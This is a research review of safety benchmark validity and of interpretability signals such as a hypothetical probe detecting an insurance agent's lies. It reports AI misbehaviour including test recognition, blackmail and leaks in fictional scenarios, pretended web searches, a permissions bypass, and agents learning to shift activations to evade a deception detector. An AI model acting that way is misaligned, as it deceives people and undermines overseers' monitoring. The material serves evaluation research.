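In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, a proportion π of 0.527. A rule that labels every record unsafe therefore gets an F1 score of 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527, or 0.690. Of the 21 models with valid results, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same rule would score 0.947.

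This rule gets such a high F1 because F1 does not directly count harmless records that are correctly recognised. A model that flags 40% of the unsafe records and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is only 0.571. Balanced accuracy, which gives unsafe and harmless records equal weight, is 0.70 for this model and 0.50 for the empty rule.

Wang and colleagues say that all five low-scoring models could tell unsafe records from harmless ones, but at least one of them barely could. Claude 3 Haiku had a balanced accuracy of 0.51, and its F1 works out at about 0.57. Two models that scored just above the empty rule had almost the same F1 but very different results on harmless records. OpenAI's o3-mini, with an F1 of 0.702, recognised 97% of them as harmless. Llama 3.1 8B, whose F1 works out at about 0.70, labelled 96% of them unsafe.

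R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the measure used. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for *specificity*, the share of harmless records that a model labels as harmless.

### Rankings that disagree

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. These are the results for five of them, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is safer:

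| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of the 18 on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so this doesn't mean any of them is wrong. But a developer who treats one of these scores as a measure of an agent's overall safety could pick a different model by switching benchmarks.

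Llama 3.1 8B may have scored well partly because it was unable to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at such a task as safe, and Llama was among the least capable models in the group. It also produced valid output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items. Its score of 0.32 covers only those items, and it could range from 0.12 to 0.74 depending on how one counts the rest.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between performance on AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge. With seven models, they had found a correlation of −0.64. That looked like a trade-off, which would make sense if models that are cautious about harmful tasks also raise more false alarms.

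Seven models are too few to establish such a pattern. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the correlation between them still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

The correlation is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about what chance would produce. The result for all 18 models is also inconclusive, because leaving out every model from a single developer changed the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

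The apparent link between capability and harmful behaviour also weakened as the group of models grew. Among 21 models, the more capable ones seemed more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44). Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. Neither correlation clearly differs from zero.

### Agreement where it should and shouldn't occur

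Psychologists have long checked tests by comparing them with others. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same attribute, and *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with tests of different attributes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should agree somewhat if they all measure it. But if they agreed just as closely with a spelling test, they would probably be measuring something more general. The high correlations that Ren and colleagues found are a problem of discriminant validity.

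Wang and colleagues found their best evidence of convergent validity for AgentHarm. They compared it with a separate test of 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three known jailbreaks. After they removed the part of both rankings that MMLU and GPQA results could predict, the remaining correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, so general knowledge does not explain the agreement. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, but not of safety in general.

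The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97 when the researchers resampled the developers. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would have fallen to +0.46 and its interval would have included zero.

The study is weaker on discriminant validity. After the same adjustment for knowledge, none of the three benchmarks had a clear relationship with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, as one would hope for a safety test. But with 18 models, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, and about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4.

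Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested both kinds of validity on five benchmarks that check models for harmful answers. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. If the benchmarks measure those categories, two of them should rank models similarly on fraud, for example, and those rankings should match more closely than one benchmark's rankings on fraud and privacy. Only four of ten categories met both conditions. Fraud and adult content did well, but privacy, political campaigning and hate did not. The study is exploratory and covers 13 open models.

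The researchers also separated each benchmark's prompts from its *scorer*, the model and instructions that judge the answers, and tried all 25 combinations. Changing the scorer moved the share of answers judged unsafe more than changing the prompts did (a typical standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but for only eight of the 13 models. In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, judged 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, judged about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

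The choice of benchmark mattered most for models in the middle of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 ranked among the three safest of the 13 models regardless of the benchmark. One model adapted for finance moved across nine places.

Very close agreement between two tests can also be suspicious. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had models answer ordinary messages from WildChat and asked a judge model to find anything wrong with the answers. They compared the resulting ranking of 11 models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or escaping oversight. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

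This could mean that everyday answers reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious reading, in which both rankings mostly reflect general quality and Petri's overall score depends heavily on common faults such as made-up facts. Comparing the rankings with a capability score like the one Ren and colleagues used would help decide between these readings.

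### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how researchers build and justify language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini reduced them further to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered 21 questions about each one, including how it defined what it measured and how it chose its test items.

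Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, readers can't tell a real difference from luck. If one model passes 82% of 200 items and another passes 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the ranking could easily reverse on a new set of items. About half (53%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks of something similar.

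These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also isn't mainly about safety, since only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes fairness and privacy. The team searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related keywords, then read the abstracts to remove papers that didn't fit. They coded the remaining benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new practices, which happened after 160 benchmarks, and then added 50 more to make sure. Two authors first practised coding on ten benchmarks, and a second author checked every later decision.

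Of the 210 benchmarks, 68% used single-turn interactions, in which the model answers one message and the test ends. Such a test can't detect a model that refuses at first but gives in when the user persists, or one that makes a harmful mistake halfway through a long task. Pass-or-fail results, where a rude remark and instructions for a weapon each count as one failure, were the main or only measure in 79%. And 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew about.

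Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Stopping when nothing new appears is a good way to find which practices exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the true share of single-turn benchmarks could differ somewhat from 68%.

### Predicting what happens after release

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome, such as whether people who pass a driving test have fewer accidents than people who fail. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs this kind of validity most, but it has the least evidence. There seems to be no published study showing that models with better scores on public safety benchmarks go on to cause less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a study of more than 300,000 medical interactions,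 in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The closest test is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting how often GPT-5 models would misbehave in ChatGPT. One was a conventional safety evaluation made up of real prompts that had caused trouble before. The other took ordinary conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply.

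The researchers looked at cases in which the actual rate of some misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The conventional evaluation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as chance, while replaying ordinary conversations did so in 12. Difficult prompts are still useful because they can reveal rare and serious failures that a sample of ordinary conversations would miss.

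Part of the difference may come from models recognising tests. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from several standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

The replay method was also used to forecast the rates themselves, and these forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release. But a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably have a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the replay method did not beat that simple forecast overall, although it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7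 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecast with the public WildChat dataset. The correlation between forecast and actual rates fell to 0.65. For someone choosing between models, the ranking of models on each kind of misbehaviour is more relevant, and there the average correlation with the real ranking was 0.57 across five models. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour associated with agents, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from 2023 and 2024.

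Both studies use AI graders to label the forecasts and the outcomes. If the graders overlook some kind of misbehaviour, they overlook it in both, and the forecast still looks accurate. The studies also measure misbehaviour rather than harm. A reply may break a content rule without hurting anyone, or pass every check and still contribute to an injury that no chat log records.

Yu and colleagues try to cover the remaining distance by calculation. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of a benchmark's prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism, which looks like similar protection. But 5.9% of WildChat conversations involved sexual content, compared with 0.8% for violence and extremism. Multiplying each category's frequency by the share that the model didn't refuse gives about 1,150 unrefused requests per 100,000 for sexual content and 120 for violence. (The paper's main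 table swaps the two categories, but its appendix has them right.)

In a second example, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on copyright prompts by estimates of how often users try such prompts, how often infringement leads to a penalty, how many queries a platform receives, and how large the damages are. The result is a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They offer this only as an illustration and did not compare it with what any platform has paid.

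## What each test catches and misses

People deciding whether to trust a signal can seldom run every test on it, and each test misses errors that another would catch.

| Test | Error it detects | Error it lets through | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | The result comes from the input or the analysis, not from anything the model learned | The model learned the signal but doesn't use it | Weights and activations |
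| Ablation or patching | Changing the signal does not change the behaviour | The edit works by an abnormal route, or a backup hides a real cause | The ability to change activations |
| Edits to stated reasons | The reasoning leaves out a planted cue, or the answer does not depend on the text | The reasoning leaves out a cause that nobody planted | Prompts and the full written reasoning |
| Counterfactual prediction | The explanation does not help anyone predict answers to altered inputs | The explanation predicts well by naming something correlated with the real cause | The ability to send many prompts |
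| Held-out conditions | The signal depends on one topic, format or source of data | The training and test data share a shortcut | Labelled cases from new conditions |
| Measurement audit | The labels, scoring or formula do not capture the attribute in the score's name | The score is sound but does not predict what happens after release | Individual test items and answers |

The tests researchers can run often depend on their access to the model. People who can only send prompts to a company's model can check whether its explanations predict its answers, but they need the company's help to randomise its weights or ablate parts of it.

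### A deception detector, from the cheapest test to the dearest

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails and wants to know when the agent lies. Its engineers have the agent write 2,000 replies, telling it to lie in half of them. They train a probe on the agent's activations from a random four fifths of the replies and test it on the rest, where it flags 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest replies. This example is invented, but Anthropic built a real detector in a similar way in 2024, using one labelled dataset to choose a direction in the activations and another to evaluate it.

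The cheapest check is arithmetic. Let s be the share of lies that the probe flags, f the share of honest replies that it flags, and π the share of all replies that are lies. Then

share of alarms that are right = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

If 1% of the agent's replies are lies, 10,000 replies contain 100 lies, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest replies, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged replies, about 16%, are lies. Catching every lie would raise this share only to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

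A detector whose alarms are usually wrong can still be useful. Reviewers would find 95 lies by reading 590 emails instead of 10,000. The engineers could also have a second detector check the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 90 of the lies and 25 of the honest replies, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be right. But two detectors trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistakes.

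*Measurement audit.* The engineers labelled a reply as a lie whenever they had told the agent to lie. They read 100 of these replies and find 12 in which the agent told the truth anyway. They correct the labels throughout the dataset and retrain the probe, which now performs slightly better. An audit of the labels can't show what the probe has learned from them.

*Null model.* The researchers train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the model with random weights. When the threshold is set to flag 5% of honest replies, these probes catch up to 70% of the lies. None does as well as the probe on the trained model, so that probe's result is significant at the 5% level, but most of its success doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The probes can pick up the instruction to lie, which was in the prompt, because even a random network preserves traces of its input.

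*Edits to stated reasons.* Before many of its lies, the agent had written something like "I have been told to lie, so I'll say the claim was late". The engineers delete these sentences, leave the replies unchanged and run the text through the model again. The probe now flags only 55% of the lies, so it had relied heavily on admissions that anyone could have read. It would probably miss many lies that the agent didn't plan in writing.

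In the *ablation* test, the engineers delete the probe's direction from the activations, have the agent write 500 new replies and pay people to check them. The agent lies as often as before, so deleting the direction does not stop the lies. The direction may have no effect on lying, or the agent may have another mechanism that takes over when the direction is removed. Neither possibility is evidence against using the probe to detect lies.

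*Counterfactual prediction.* The engineers suspect that the agent lies because its standing instructions tell it to keep payouts low. They remove that instruction and collect 30 new replies to each of 50 emails that the agent had answered with a lie. Then they ask an observer to predict which lies will become rarer. The observer does no better with the probe's scores than without them, so the scores don't help explain the lies.

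*Held-out conditions.* This test is the hardest to run because it requires unprompted lies with reliable labels. Developers often have no real cases before release, so they fabricate them. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated them. The insurance company can instead check the agent's real replies against its own claims records. On these replies, the probe flags 60% of the lies and 12% of the honest replies. If 1% of replies were lies, fewer than 5% of the replies it flagged would be lies.

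The engineers then retrain the probe on a wider range of lies and test it on a fresh set of real replies. It flags 85% of the lies and 2% of the honest replies, so 30% of its alarms would be right. If they only wanted an alarm, they could have skipped the ablation and the prediction test and spent the money on more real cases.

### What each use requires

*Detection* needs a correlation that holds in the conditions where people will use the detector. *Explanation* needs a causal link, because someone who asks why the agent lied wants to know what would have made it tell the truth. *Control* needs an intervention that works without harmful side effects. For example, steering that stops the agent from lying is no use if it also stops the agent from paying valid claims.

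The uses also differ in how precisely researchers must identify the model's features. Detection can tolerate a good deal of ambiguity, but editing a single fact can tolerate very little. Joshi and colleagues place steering in between. Steering may need only the right group of directions, since changing several related aspects of honesty together might do no harm. A method precise enough for detection may therefore fail at editing, and that failure wouldn't contradict the earlier success.

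A signal doesn't have to cause a behavior to detect it well, just as a barometer doesn't have to cause rain to predict it. A signal with a causal role can also make a poor detector. For example, a direction that affects the agent's honesty might also be active in hundreds of harmless situations, so a detector built on it would raise many false alarms. If developers used only signals with a proven causal role, they would have to give up detectors that already work, such as the probes on Google's Gemini models.

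AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies so that automatic safeguards or people can step in. A monitor can do this without explaining the cause of an alarm, because the people who respond can investigate it. They still need to know how often the monitor is wrong. AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

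### Training against a signal

A detector is most at risk when developers use it in training. Suppose the insurance company rewards its agent for low payouts and subtracts the probe's score as a penalty. A lie that avoids a payout earns 1 point, the probe's score is 2 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, and the agent can end up behaving in one of three ways:

| Behaviour after training | Reward | Penalty | Total |
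|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, with the same activations as before | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Lie, with activations shifted to lower the score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than a lie the probe detects, but a lie the probe misses earns even more. If the probe's direction has no effect on what the model writes, the model can shift its activations along that direction without lowering the reward. Training may still produce honesty first if that takes a smaller change. A causal direction offers some protection, because shifting activations along it would also change the model's behaviour, but the model might learn to lie in another way.

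A detector can also lose its value even when training makes the agent more honest. Suppose the engineers retrain the agent on the 95 lies that the original probe caught, and it stops telling lies of that kind. The number of lies per 10,000 replies falls from 100 to 5, but the remaining five are the ones the probe missed, so it now catches none. If the engineers judged the agent only by the probe, they would think it never lied.

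If training penalises incriminating sentences in a chain of thought, the model may stop writing them but keep the behaviour they revealed. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of both training and decisions about which version of a model to keep, and by testing the other detectors on new labelled cases after each round of training.

### How developers use these signals

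When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards often include results from tools that read a model's activations. In the CHIVE results of Karvonen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, these tools had not helped anyone predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The researchers considered what this means for the use of such tools in system cards.

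System cards tend to make a different kind of claim, about what a model believed at the time. Karvonen and colleagues give the example "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This reassures readers only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought this was forbidden. CHIVE found the tools to be poor evidence for such counterfactual claims, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that people should treat causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive.

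They recommend checking such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but changing only the suspected cause is often hard. For instance, telling the model that the bypass is forbidden might also make it suspect a test. Investigators also often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that developers state which evidence was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. This would take little work, since someone only has to write down their conclusions from the transcript before looking at the tool's output.

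They still consider the tools valuable. If a tool's output mentions concealment unprompted, investigators have something to follow up. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. But picking striking outputs from many candidates carries the usual risk of chance hits.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic also uses tools that turn activations into text in monitors for its production models, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. This fits the CHIVE results, because a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong. The results matter more for another use Lindsey describes, investigating why a model misbehaved. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation influenced it, and the tools did not help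 with the second kind of question.

Developers have a reason to use imperfect tools now. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a weak signal from activations may become more useful, provided it catches problems that the text does not reveal.

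### Proposed standards of evidence

Researchers have proposed several standards for deciding when a signal supports a claim. One would require the insurance company's engineers to compare the probe with null models and report the uncertainty. Another would require them to write that the probe "predicts" lies, not that it has found the agent's "intention to deceive". A third would apply if they claimed that deleting the probe's direction reduced lying. They would then have to show that deleting a direction trained on scrambled labels did not have a similar effect.

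*Reporting the whole inference.* *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the real one. Researchers should state which questions it has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allowed and how they score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

error(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

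where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For the insurance company's probe, each question is whether a particular reply is a lie, and D is 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers should report the error of their best explanation, because a high error suggests that they allowed the wrong kind. They should also say whether other explanations fit equally well, give the uncertainty, compare the result with null models and state what the claim covers.

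Much of this takes little compute even for large models, since nobody has to retrain the model. Some null models, such as randomly rotated activations, need at most one extra pass through the network, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. It is much harder to find out whether another explanation would fit equally well, and the paper leaves the general conditions for this to future research.

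*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to researchers who expect better methods to solve the problem without new statistical rules. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. Researchers who want to find the one true algorithm they believe a network implements also need evidence that rules out the alternatives. The paper's standard has a loophole, because researchers can choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer as long as they disclose the choice. The standard does not apply to studies of what people understand or to exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses.

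*Matching claims to evidence.* Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to compare the level of a claim (association, intervention or counterfactual) with the level of the evidence. If the claim is stronger, they can weaken the wording or collect the missing evidence. Suppose patching a component into a failing run restores the right answer. To support the claim that the model needs this component, researchers should also damage it in a successful run and check whether the model then gets the answer wrong.

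Changing the wording takes almost no effort, but getting better evidence can take a lot. Interventions require many experiments and often people to label the results, and Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain. Checking the wording automatically is cheap but unreliable. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot study, eight language models graded the claims for about $139 in total. Agreement between seven of the models on the strength of a claim was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 53.5% of the claims to be potentially too strong in the main annotation but only 41.9% in a rerun through an automated procedure.

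In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving from reverse-engineering whole models to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. On this view, a method that works on a well-chosen practice task has been shown to be useful, whether or not its causal claims are established. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task carries over only if it rules out explanations that would hold there but fail on the real problem. They point to probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed.

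For a detector, the two sides are fairly close, because a test on realistic new data both measures usefulness and rules out some rival explanations. They differ more when no realistic test exists, for example when developers want to know how a method will work on models far more capable than today's. The developers then have to test the method on a substitute task, and they need some reason to think the result will carry over to the real one.

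*Scrambling what the claim is about.* Eftekharizadeh proposes the strictest of these standards, for claims that a model's explanation of an answer draws on the thing that caused it. Researchers should pair every positive result with a control made in the same way but without the information in question. The control has to match the kind of evidence:

- If a few components seem to carry the effect, compare them with others of the same kind and general importance.
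- If copying activations between runs has an effect, copy activations from a run with a different cue.
- If editing along a direction has an effect, fit another direction to scrambled labels.

Eftekharizadeh used the control for copied activations in his own study, where the cue was an answer that an expert had supposedly chosen. Copying activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained itself moved his measure by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option still moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting outside activations, regardless of which option the expert had chosen.

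For edits along a direction, the standard requires researchers to show with confidence that the control reproduces less than half of the effect, and to report how much each edit changed the activations. If the claim fails, they may conclude only that it is "not established", since the model could use the information in a way they didn't test. They must also fix the analysis in advance, look at the final test data only once and repeat the random parts with three seeds. The need for separate test data is clear from one of Eftekharizadeh's own results, in which deleting the direction in Llama-3.2-1B seemed to have a small but clear effect on the data he used to settle the design. On the test data, the estimate had the opposite sign and did not clearly differ from zero.

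The main limitation is that researchers must already know the cause they are testing for. Eftekharizadeh planted a cue in the prompt and ran each of 2,116 questions with and without it, which is impossible for a lie whose cause nobody has found. He acknowledges that a bias acquired in training may be weaker or more spread out than a sentence in the prompt, so results with a planted cue may not apply to it. A result of "not established" means that a developer should not cite the explanation as a reason for releasing the model, but a developer who has to decide next week may object that this is little guidance.
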